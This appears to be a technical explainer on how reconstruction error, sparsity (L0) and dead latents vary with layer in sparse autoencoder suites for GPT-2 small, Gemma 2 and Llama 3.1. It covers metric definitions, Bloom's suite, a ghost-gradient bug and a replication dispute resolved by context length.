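# How reconstruction error, sparsity and dead latents vary with layer in sparse autoencoder suites

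## What a per-layer suite measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs each activation vector of a larger network from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, while the learned directions often respond to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script. A suite is a set of SAEs trained with the same recipe on all or most layers of one model. Each SAE has its own quality measures, including its reconstruction error, the number of directions active per token and the share of the dictionary that stays unused. Researchers can plot these measures by layer to see how they change with depth.

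Such curves partly reflect the language model, but they also depend on how the researchers trained the SAEs and defined each metric. One common definition can make reconstruction appear to improve when it is getting worse.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, for block $\ell$,

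$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

This running sum is the residual stream. It has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 blocks in GPT-2 small, compared with 4,096 coordinates and 32 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B. Early blocks affect later ones only through this stream, so most per-layer suites include it and people usually compare its curves.

### Encoder, decoder and three kinds of sparsity

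The case for SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis. On this view a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have coordinates: each concept has its own direction, and interference stays tolerable because only a few concepts are present at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the form that later work took over. For an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates and a dictionary of $M$ latents, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$, the encoder and decoder are

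$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one such direction together with its activation, and the number of latents is the width of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, so they could not compare layers.

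Nothing in these two equations makes $f(x)$ sparse. The original method adds a penalty on total activation, the L1 penalty, to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises activation. Training also has to hold the decoder columns at unit length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every column. Researchers care about the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses total activation instead. This causes what Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a correct activation of 1, and $\lambda = 1$. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, and the minimum lies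 at $f = 1/2$. The SAE has found the right direction, but the activation is half what it should be, so part of the reconstruction error of any L1-trained SAE comes from the penalty itself.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a TopK activation. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises squared error alone. The JumpReLU SAE, described in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Inputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The loss adds $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever the size of its activation. Because this kind of threshold provides almost no gradient for training, the method relies on approximate gradients.

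The most important choice behind a depth curve is which quantity the researcher fixes. With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, so it stays nearly constant across layers, and differences between layers appear mainly in the error. With an L1 penalty, or a JumpReLU SAE trained at one value of $\lambda$, both the number of active latents and the error can vary between layers, so neither curve can be interpreted without the other.

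### One recipe at every layer

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) keeps the dictionary size fixed so that changes in dead latents or model loss from layer to layer give some indication of how the underlying features change with depth. Its 12 SAEs have 24,576 latents each and were all trained with the same L1 coefficient on 300 million tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, at several levels of sparsity for each layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trains TopK SAEs with $k = 50$ on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then replaces the strict top 50 with a threshold that lets through 50 latents on average.

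A per-layer suite works as a controlled comparison. If width, training text and sparsity setting are the same at every layer, then a difference between layer 3 and layer 9 must come from the activations or from how the training recipe interacts with them. For example, activations usually get larger with depth, so the same penalty coefficient may not encourage sparsity equally strongly at every layer.

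Using the same settings also does not guarantee the same amount of training. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, the model card of 30 SAEs for a small open model, calls its layers "directly comparable" because they all share the same hyperparameters. Yet the runs lasted from 2,001 to 5,000 steps, or roughly 66 to 164 million tokens, because the stopping rule was a plateau in explained variance. According to the card, the scores of the three deepest layers were still climbing when training stopped. Their low explained variance is therefore a lower bound on what longer training would reach.

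### L0 and firing frequency

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}\big].$$

The firing frequency $p_i$ of latent $i$, also called its feature density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. The two are tied together exactly. The number of active latents on a token is a sum of ones and zeros, one for each latent, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

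$$\text{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i , \qquad \text{and the mean firing frequency is } \frac{\text{L0}}{M} .$$

The identity holds whether or not latents fire together. An SAE with an L0 of 50 and 32,768 latents has a mean firing frequency of $50/32{,}768$, or about 0.15%. With 131,072 latents and the same L0, the mean is about 0.04%.

Several observations about suites follow arithmetically from this. He and colleagues note that the firing frequencies of their wider SAEs shift towards lower values; with $k$ fixed and the width four times as large, the mean has to fall to a quarter. They also aim to keep latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the dictionary. At an L0 of 50, at most 500 latents can fire that often, since 500 times 0.1 is 50. In a dictionary of 32,768 that is 1.5%, so every SAE in the suite with that L0 meets the target automatically. In a TopK suite of constant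 width, the mean frequency can vary only a little with layer, though the spread around it can vary much more. In the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, where $k$ is 50 and the width 18,432 throughout, the measured L0 runs from 43.1 to 50.1, so the mean stays between 0.23% and 0.27%.

Researchers look at the spread of firing frequencies in a density histogram, which counts latents by the base-10 logarithm of their frequency. According to Bloom, most latents in a healthy SAE fall between about −5 (or −4) and −3, which means they fire on between one token in 100,000 (or 10,000) and one in 1,000. He counts latents to the right of −2, which fire on more than one token in 100, as dense, and finds that they help reconstruction a great deal but are hard to interpret. Dead latents never fire over some stated number of tokens, so the logarithm of their frequency would be minus infinity.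 Plotting code therefore adds a tiny constant to the frequency, which puts dead latents in a spike at the far left.

The mean frequency is a poor guide to where most latents fall in the histogram. Bloom's SAE for layer 9 has an L0 of 71.1, so its mean frequency is 0.29%, or −2.5 on the logarithmic axis, which is above the range he describes as healthy. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. L0 may therefore rise from one layer to the next because many latents fire slightly more often, or because a handful fire nearly all the time.

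### Reconstruction error

The plainest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. It is of little use for comparing layers. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out, later layers tend to have activations with larger norms, and the raw error grows with them. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial predictor that outputs the mean activation $\mu$ for every token. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained,

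$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

Lieberum and colleagues define explained variance as one minus the ratio of the SAE's reconstruction error to the error of always predicting the mean activation. An SAE that always outputs the mean therefore scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Gao and colleagues also divide by the error of predicting the mean, but they first rescale every activation vector to unit length, so that a token with a very large activation counts no more than any other.

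He and colleagues define explained variance without subtracting the mean:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{uncentred}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The average squared length of the activations is the squared length of their mean plus their variance. If $r$ is the ratio of squared mean to variance, and the numerator and denominator of the uncentred score are each averaged over tokens, the score equals $1 - \text{FVU}/(1+r)$. For example, if the squared mean is four times the variance and the SAE's error is 20% of the variance, the centred score is 80% and the uncentred score is $1 - 0.2/5$, or 96%. On the same activations, an SAE that outputs the mean vector for every token, and so carries no information about the text, would have an uncentred score of 80%.

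Because $r$ can differ from layer to layer, this bonus can change the shape of a depth curve, which a constant bonus would not. For example, an early layer with an FVU of 0.2 and $r = 1$ has an uncentred score of 90%, while a later layer with an FVU of 0.4 and $r = 4$ scores 92%, even though its SAE misses twice as much of the variation. The two definitions nearly agree where the mean is small, so the size of the distortion has to be measured for each model and layer.

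The order of averaging also affects the reported error. Some evaluation code divides error by squared distance from the mean for each token and then averages the ratios, instead of dividing the average error by the average squared distance. This gives more weight to tokens whose activations lie close to the mean. Rankings within a suite usually stay the same, but figures computed by the two methods do not belong on the same axis.

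Error figures also mean little without L0. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE evaluations, includes a principal component analysis baseline that treats every principal component as a latent. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of coordinates in the vector. If an SAE at layer 9 has five times the L0 of one at layer 1, the higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, other things being equal. A fair comparison needs either equal L0 or a curve of error against L0 for each layer.

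### What the model loses

A small error may fall on something that the model needs, and a large one on something it ignores. Researchers test this by splicing: they run the language model, replace the activation at one layer by the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining blocks continue from there. Delta loss is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the model's average penalty for its next-token predictions, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm):

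$$\Delta = \text{CE}(\text{spliced}) - \text{CE}(\text{original}).$$

SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly equal FVU for SAEs trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but consistently higher delta loss for those on the residual stream. They conjecture that a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small part of the stream, so reconstructing its output poorly does limited damage, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. However, He and colleagues report that their residual-stream SAEs generally do better than the others on both delta loss and explained variance.

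Many sources rescale delta loss into a percentage, called loss recovered or the cross-entropy loss score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\text{spliced}) - \text{CE}(\text{original})}{\text{CE}(\text{ablated}) - \text{CE}(\text{original})},$$

where "ablated" means that zeros replace the activation. For the output of one MLP this is a reasonable yardstick, because the rest of the residual stream passes by untouched. On the residual stream itself, zeros at every position wipe out all that the model has computed so far, including which words it was given. Its predictions then no longer depend on the text, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

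Bloom's figures for GPT-2 small show the effect. The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3 nats, which rises to 3.57 when the layer-11 reconstruction is spliced in. If we assume, for illustration, an ablation loss of 11 nats, close to that of random guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, loss recovered is $1 - 0.27/7.7$, or about 96.5%. Yet the 0.27-nat increase raises perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among) from 27 to about 36. At layer 9, the spliced loss is 3.45 and loss recovered is 98.1%. Delta loss nearly doubles between the two layers, from 0.15 to 0.27 nats, while loss recovered changes by less than two percentage points.

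Bloom warns in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* (2024) that the score "inflates the apparent quality" on the residual stream. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in performs like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The measure is still in use. It is one of the two core metrics of *SAEBench*, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* defines it with zeros as the baseline. The ablation loss may also change with layer, which would distort a depth curve. With an ablation loss of 7 instead of 11, the same 0.27-nat increase in loss would score 92.7%. Delta loss avoids both problems, so it is the better quantity to plot.

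### Which tokens enter the averages

All of these figures are averages over tokens, so they depend on which tokens are included. *SAEBench* leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text or pad it, because some SAEs never saw them in training. Lieberum and colleagues leave them out too. Reconstruction error also varies with position in the text. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that it was close to zero at the very first tokens and then rose fast, and for residual-stream SAEs it kept rising before it gradually levelled off. An evaluation on short texts therefore makes reconstruction look better than it would on longer ones. *SAEBench* uses sequences of 128 tokens and Lieberum and colleagues use 1,024, so their figures are not directly comparable. Comparing layers within one suite is safer, because every layer is evaluated on the same sequences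 and Lieberum and colleagues saw qualitatively similar position effects at the other layers they examined.

### Where "layer 11" is

A layer number can refer to the residual stream before a block or after it. Interpretability code calls these two points "resid_pre" and "resid_post". *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), for example, patches activations at "resid_post". Neuronpedia, a public browser for SAE latents, lists Bloom's layer-0 SAE at "resid_pre" of block 0, where the stream contains only the token and position embeddings. The Gemma and Llama suites also count from zero, but they take the stream after the block.

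| Suite | "Layer n" is | First SAE sits | Last SAE sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Bloom) | the input to block n | before any block | after 11 of 12 blocks |
| Gemma 2 2B (Lieberum and colleagues) | the output of block n | after 1 of 26 blocks | after all 26 blocks |
| Llama 3.1 8B (He and colleagues) | the output of block n | after 1 of 32 blocks | after all 32 blocks |

The input to each block is the output of the block before it, so Bloom's layer 11 is layer 10 in the other convention. The numbering differs even between SAEs for the same model. Gao and colleagues place their layer 8 of GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through the network, which fits the output of the ninth of its twelve blocks. That is layer 9 in Bloom's numbering.

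A shift of one block hardly matters in the middle of a deep model, but at the ends it changes which activations the curve covers. Bloom's curve begins with the raw embeddings, which the Gemma and Llama suites leave out, and stops before the last block has written to the residual stream. The last residual-stream SAE for Llama works on the vector just before the model applies its final normalisation and predicts the next token. An upturn or downturn at the last point of one curve may therefore have no counterpart in another because the other suite has no SAE there.

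## GPT-2 small: twelve dictionaries trained with one penalty

Joseph Bloom's suite for GPT-2 small, released in February 2024, uses the same training settings for all twelve layers. Each SAE takes the input to one block and has 24,576 latents, 32 for every coordinate of the residual stream. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of web text, with an L1 coefficient of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$. His model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, lists the same settings. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the configuration page for the first SAE, adds that the training texts were 128 tokens long. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and the shorter training length later caused trouble.

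Bloom wanted a faster way to train SAEs, because a week earlier one with about 50,000 latents had taken him 20 hours and a billion tokens, with three pauses to reset dead latents. A run for the new suite took about three hours. He attributes the speedup to a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, a better starting value for the decoder bias, and "ghost gradients", an extra training signal for dead latents. He had also halved the width, which mattered more than he first thought.

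The table comes from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Total activation is the sum of all latent activations on a token, averaged over tokens. The L1 penalty applies to this quantity. Spliced loss is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Without the replacement, the loss is about 3.3 nats.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Latents alive | Spliced loss | Total activation |
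|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 83.4% | 3.33 | 41.04 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 80.0% | 3.37 | 51.88 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 | 74.96 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 | 90.23 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 99.7% | 3.45 | 108.59 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 | 136.07 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 100% | 3.45 | 138.05 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 | 167.35 |
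| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 | 198.42 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 100% | 3.52 | 215.11 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 | 270.13 |

### Error and L0 read together

Explained variance falls with each layer from 0 to 10, and the unexplained share grows about tenfold, from 0.85% to 8.88%. It falls fastest between layers 2 and 4, by more than a percentage point per layer, and the decline slows to about half a point per layer between layers 7 and 9. Explained variance rises again to 93.30% at layer 11, slightly above its value at layer 7.

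L0 rises from about 12 in the first layer to 71 at layer 9, drops to 54 at layer 10 and ends at 59. In the summary at the top of the post, Bloom instead gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer and doesn't explain the difference. Bloom may have mistakenly used the total activation at layer 0, which is 4.58. With either figure, L0 rises steeply through the middle of the model.

From layer 0 to layer 9, each successive SAE uses more latents per token (L0) but explains less of the variance. If Bloom had forced the layer-9 SAE down to layer 1's 15 latents per token, its reconstruction would have become worse, widening the gap between the two layers. The first ten layers' order by reconstruction error therefore holds even though their L0 differs, at least for this width and this amount of training.

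Layer 10 has a lower L0 and a larger error than layer 9. Its activations may be harder to reconstruct, but a stricter penalty on equally difficult activations would produce the same pattern, and the table does not show which explanation is right. Layer 11 has a lower L0 and higher explained variance than layers 8 and 9, so its activations seem easier to reconstruct than theirs. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, also notes this improvement near the end.

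Some of the error in later layers may come from shrinkage. A reader commented under the post that reconstructions in those layers are shorter, relative to the original activations, than in earlier layers. The reader suggested freezing the encoder after training, which fixes L0, and then retraining the decoder or rescaling the latents. That would show how much of the decline is due to activations being too small, but the post reports no such test.

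### Latents alive and spliced loss

About 4,900 latents, or 20% of the dictionary, are dead at each of layers 0 and 2. The share is 13.7% at layer 3 and 2.3% at layer 4, and the table shows no dead latents from layer 6 onwards. The early SAEs therefore reconstruct better with fewer live latents and a lower L0. Bloom's training report suggests that the later layers might benefit from larger SAEs, and a reader proposed varying the width to see whether that closes part of the gap in error.

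The loss curve has a different shape from the error curve. Between layers 4 and 9, the unexplained variance nearly doubles, from 4.23% to 7.95%, while the spliced loss stays at 3.44 or 3.45. Layer 3 has a smaller error than any of those six layers but a higher loss, 3.48. Between layers 10 and 11, explained variance improves by more than two percentage points, but the loss rises from 3.52 to 3.57.

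The bump at layer 3 is the least certain of these observations. It is only 0.03 or 0.04 nats, and Bloom later wondered in the comments whether his loss figures came from a very small batch at the end of training, which would make them noisy. The rise over the last two layers is several times larger. The post rounds the original loss to 3.3, so each delta loss could be off by up to 0.05, but this error is the same at every layer and doesn't change the shape of the curve.

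Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good", but one commenter answered that an increase of 0.3 nats is roughly the difference between the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. A reply agreed that something similar was probably true for GPT-2, but warned that the two model families use different tokenizers and test data. Each figure in the table comes from splicing in a single SAE. Bloom had not tried several at once, although in one or two earlier checks he had seen errors from an early layer propagate to later ones.

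### One coefficient and growing activations

In the post, Bloom credits Georg Lang with a possible explanation for the rise in L0. Activations in GPT-2 small have larger norms in later layers, and the two terms of the training loss scale differently with the norm.

Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations $x$ with squared error $E$ and total activation $S$, so that its loss is $E + \lambda S$. Now multiply every activation vector by a factor $c$. An SAE with the same directions, and with its biases and latent activations multiplied by $c$, makes the same relative error and has the same L0. Its squared error is $c^2E$ and its total activation is $cS$, so the loss becomes

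$$c^2E + \lambda cS = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c}S\right).$$

The factor outside the brackets does not affect which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on the larger activations with coefficient $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with coefficient $\lambda/c$. If activations are four times as long at a late layer as at an early one, the same $\lambda$ penalises activity a quarter as strongly at the late layer.

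With $\lambda = 1$, shrinkage halves a latent whose correct activation is 1. If the correct activation is 4, training settles at 3.5, so only an eighth is missing. A latent with a correct activation of 0.4 stays off, because any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. If its correct activation were four times as large, at 1.6, the latent would switch on at 1.1. Lang's argument thus predicts both a higher L0 and better reconstruction in late layers. L0 fits this prediction up to layer 9, but explained variance falls with depth instead of rising, as Bloom notes.

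The effect is stronger for SAEs that penalise the number of active latents directly, as JumpReLU SAEs do. Multiplying the activations by $c$ leaves that number, $N$, unchanged:

$$c^2E + \lambda N = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}N\right).$$

The effective penalty is now divided by $c^2$, so activations four times as long reduce it by a factor of 16. Leaving out an isolated latent whose correct activation is $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error, and including it adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so including it lowers the loss when $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$. In the units of the original activations, this cut-off falls from $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to $\sqrt{\lambda}/c$, a reduction of only a factor of 4 when $c$ is 4.

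Bloom's table allows a rough estimate of $c$. If the active latents on a token have similar activations and nearly perpendicular directions of unit length, the length of the reconstruction, measured from the decoder bias, is about the total activation divided by the square root of L0. This gives 1.3 at layer 0, 10.7 at layer 1, 23.5 at layer 9 and 35.1 at layer 11. Even this rough estimate shows that L0 does not simply follow length. Between layers 0 and 1, the activations become about eight times as long, but L0 rises by only 2.4 latents. Between layers 1 and 9, their length roughly doubles, while L0 increases almost fivefold. At layer 10 the activations are longer still, yet L0 falls by a quarter. A weakening penalty may contribute to the rise in L0, but it cannot produce this pattern alone.

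### What the training code divided by

Lang's derivation assumes the code used plain squared error. Two comments under the post say it did not, and they disagree about what it used instead.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had published his own dictionaries, said the code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Both quantities grow as $c^2$, so the loss on the larger activations would be $E + \lambda cS$. The penalty would then get stricter with depth, the opposite of Lang's conclusion. Another reader quoted a line of code that divides by the length of the centred activation vector (the square root of its summed squares) and asked why the square root was there. Length grows as $c$, so with this division both terms of the loss would grow as $c$ and the balance between them would not change.

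| Training loss | Loss on activations $c$ times as long | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error plus L1 | $c^2E + \lambda cS$ | $\lambda/c$ |
| Squared error divided by length, plus L1 | $cE + \lambda cS$ | $\lambda$ |
| Squared error divided by variance, plus L1 | $E + \lambda cS$ | $\lambda c$ |
| Squared error plus L0 | $c^2E + \lambda N$ | $\lambda/c^2$ |

The quoted line of code is more specific evidence than either description in words. If that line trained the suite, the penalty was about equally strong at every layer, and the rises in L0 and error both reflect the activations. If Marks is right, L0 rose even though the penalty was pushing it down. The recipe itself helps to raise L0 only if Lang is right. It is unclear from the thread which version is correct. The ordering of layers 0 to 9 holds in all three cases because it is based on the L0 and error that the SAEs actually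 reached.

Marks proposed using the length of the error without squaring or dividing it. Both terms then grow in proportion to $c$, so one coefficient means the same thing at every layer. He also noticed that Bloom's code averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, while the usual definition sums it. A coefficient of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ in Bloom's code therefore corresponds to about 0.06 under the usual definition. This doesn't affect the comparison between layers, but it would mislead anyone who copied the coefficient into other code.

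*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate post, also starts from the observation that squared error grows with the square of the input's length, while the L1 term grows only in proportion to it. Its experiments cover every layer of GPT-2 small, but use MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. In two runs with ordinary SAEs, layers with longer inputs tended to have larger latent activations, although a straight line fitted the points poorly. The post also tests a modified SAE that squashes each latent into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty on these latents no longer grows with the input, much like a penalty on L0, so the method has to correct for the square of the average input length at each layer. With that correction, the relationship to input length disappeared.

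Latent activations in the modified SAEs still rose and then fell over the layers. The post conjectures, without testing it, that activations are more discrete near the input, where they come from individual tokens, and near the output, where they have to determine a next token. The experiments are small and concern MLP outputs, so they support the scaling argument but don't show how much of Bloom's L0 curve it accounts for.

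### The ghost-gradient bug

Ghost gradients complicate the share of latents alive because they give dead latents a way to recover. A dead latent cannot recover through ordinary training because the input to its ReLU is always negative, so its output is always zero and small changes to its weights don't change that. Ghost gradients run the dead latents through a second calculation that replaces the ReLU with an exponential. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so training can adjust the latents towards the part of the activation that the SAE has failed to reconstruct.

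Within a day of publication, someone pointed out that Bloom's code applied the exponential after the ReLU. For a dead latent, the ReLU turns every negative input into zero, and the exponential of zero is always 1. Because this output is constant, the dead latent's encoder weights still receive no gradient.

Bloom reran parts of the training and revised his explanation. Ghost gradients had not worked as intended, and the later layers had few dead latents because he had cut the width from about 50,000. With a correct implementation, he could reduce the number of dead latents further. Since the bug and the width were the same at all twelve layers, neither can explain by itself why 20% of latents die at layer 2 and none at layer 8. But a wider dictionary would probably have had dead latents in the late layers too, and working ghost gradients might have revived many of the early ones.

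### A failed replication and its cause

Marks also tried to reproduce the table with his own evaluation code. He picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random, and after a first attempt he repeated the test on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages Bloom had trained on.

| Measure | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 98.37% | 95% | 93.08% | 86% |
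| L0 | 14.68 | 15 | 57.29 | 59.2 |
| Latents alive | 83.4% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Spliced loss | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

The L0 values agreed closely. The counts of live latents differed because Marks had counted over only 8,192 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, in which case it would look dead.

Marks suspected that Bloom's code had not subtracted the mean activation before computing explained variance, which would inflate the result. Bloom agreed that this step was missing. He recomputed both layers with it and reported results very similar to the originals, but didn't give the new numbers. If so, the mean is small enough at those layers to make little difference. The thread doesn't include this check for the other ten layers.

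The serious problem was the difference in losses. At layer 1, splicing in the reconstruction had raised the model's loss by about 0.03 nats in Bloom's test and by more than 3 nats in Marks's. Marks thought there was an even chance that the bug was in his own code, but he also wondered whether Bloom had counted padding tokens, which are trivial to predict. Bloom suggested that Marks might have taken activations from the wrong place or used unsuitable text. Marks had already checked his activations against a second software library, and the OpenWebText test ruled out unsuitable text as the cause. Bloom then loaded one of Marks's dictionaries, got poor results, and concluded that the two codebases treated the decoder bias differently. He withdrew that explanation after he tested all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs and it worked for only some.

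Logan Riggs, another researcher, traced the difference in loss figures to text length. Bloom had evaluated on texts of 128 tokens, the length he used in training, while Marks's texts could be of any length. The reconstructions deteriorated sharply after the 128th token. Marks reproduced Bloom's results when he cut his texts to 128 tokens, and both sets of figures were correct for the text lengths used.

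The likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so an SAE trained on 128-token texts was never trained on activations containing the vectors for positions 129 to 1,024. Marks found no such deterioration in a dictionary he trained on a small Pythia model, which uses rotary embeddings. These encode position inside the attention calculation and add nothing to the residual stream. But Marks had also trained on texts of varying length, with padding, so his comparison does not isolate the cause. A commenter thought that changing either the position method or the training length would prevent the problem.

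On longer texts, the layer-1 SAE had a higher spliced loss than the layer-7 SAE, 6.45 against 4.38, which reverses their order in Bloom's table. Layer 1 still had the higher explained variance, 95% against 86%. The unexplained 5% evidently contained something the model depends on, and position is an obvious candidate. Marks warned that for anyone using the SAEs on ordinary inputs, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly", and suggested that researchers publish the loss both at the training length and on longer texts. The table's loss column applies only to the first 128 tokens of a text, which limits what the depth curves can show.

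### OpenAI's dictionaries for the same model

A second suite for GPT-2 small could show which aspects of Bloom's curves come from his training recipe. OpenAI has released two sets of SAEs for the model, which Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* dates to December 2023 and June 2024. The later release accompanies the TopK paper by Gao and colleagues, who describe it as a full suite. It extends beyond the residual stream, and Neuronpedia also hosts OpenAI dictionaries with about 128,000 latents for attention-layer outputs.

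The design would suit a comparison across layers. Gao and colleagues rescale activations to unit length, so growth in their length with depth cannot change the balance of the training loss, and TopK holds L0 fixed. Comparing the errors of such SAEs at all twelve layers, with the same width and $k$, would test directly whether later activations are harder to reconstruct.

The main text of the paper gives no such series. Its experiments on GPT-2 small use layer 8, which is layer 9 in Bloom's numbering, and Neuronpedia's list of releases contains no error figures. Gao and colleagues chose a layer near the end of the network because they expected it to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. This expectation fits the turn in Bloom's curves after layer 9, but they did not present a comparison of layers to support it.

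The two projects' published errors are not directly comparable, even at the one layer they share. Gao and colleagues train on texts of 64 tokens, half the length of Bloom's. They also rescale activation vectors to the same length, which removes differences between tokens that count towards the variance in Bloom's measure. OpenAI's SAEs are public, so a researcher could run both suites on the same texts and score them with the same formula.

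## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: several sparsity levels at each layer

Bloom's suite has one SAE per layer, so L0 and error both change from one layer to the next. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, has several SAEs of different sparsity at each layer it covers, so researchers can compare two layers at the same L0. Lieberum and colleagues covered all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, plus three layers of the 27B model.

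Each layer has SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the block. On the residual stream, two widths cover every layer, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B model. The narrower SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the wider ones on 8 billion, so SAEs of the same width had the same amount of training at every layer. They also had the same learning rate and batch size. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting all sparsity levels.

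### Putting the layers on one scale

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which multiplying the input activations by $c$ weakens the sparsity penalty by a factor of $c^2$ relative to the reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues report that activation norms in Gemma 2 can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they divide the activations at each site by a constant that makes the mean squared norm 1. After training, they fold the constant back into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in the original activations.

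The coefficient $\lambda$ then has the same meaning at every layer. It is the smallest reduction in squared error, as a share of the mean squared norm, that justifies one more active latent. For example, SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model with $\lambda = 6 \times 10^{-4}$ have an L0 of about 50, and an extra latent is justified only if it reduces the squared error by at least 0.06% of the mean squared norm.

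The rescaling leaves one difference between layers, because the mean squared norm includes the mean activation as well as the variance. Let $r$ again be the ratio of squared mean to variance. After rescaling, the variance is $1/(1+r)$, so for $N$ active latents the training loss is

$$\frac{\text{FVU}}{1+r} + \lambda N = \frac{1}{1+r}\Big(\text{FVU} + \lambda(1+r)N\Big).$$

The penalty is stricter, relative to the variance that the SAE has to explain, at layers with a large mean. If the squared mean equals the variance, the penalty is twice as strict as at a layer with no mean. The paper does not report $r$ by layer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

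### Why the same penalty gives different L0

Suppose $E(L)$ is the lowest squared error that an SAE can reach at one layer with an L0 of $L$. Training minimises $E(L) + \lambda L$, and the minimum lies where

$$-E'(L) = \lambda .$$

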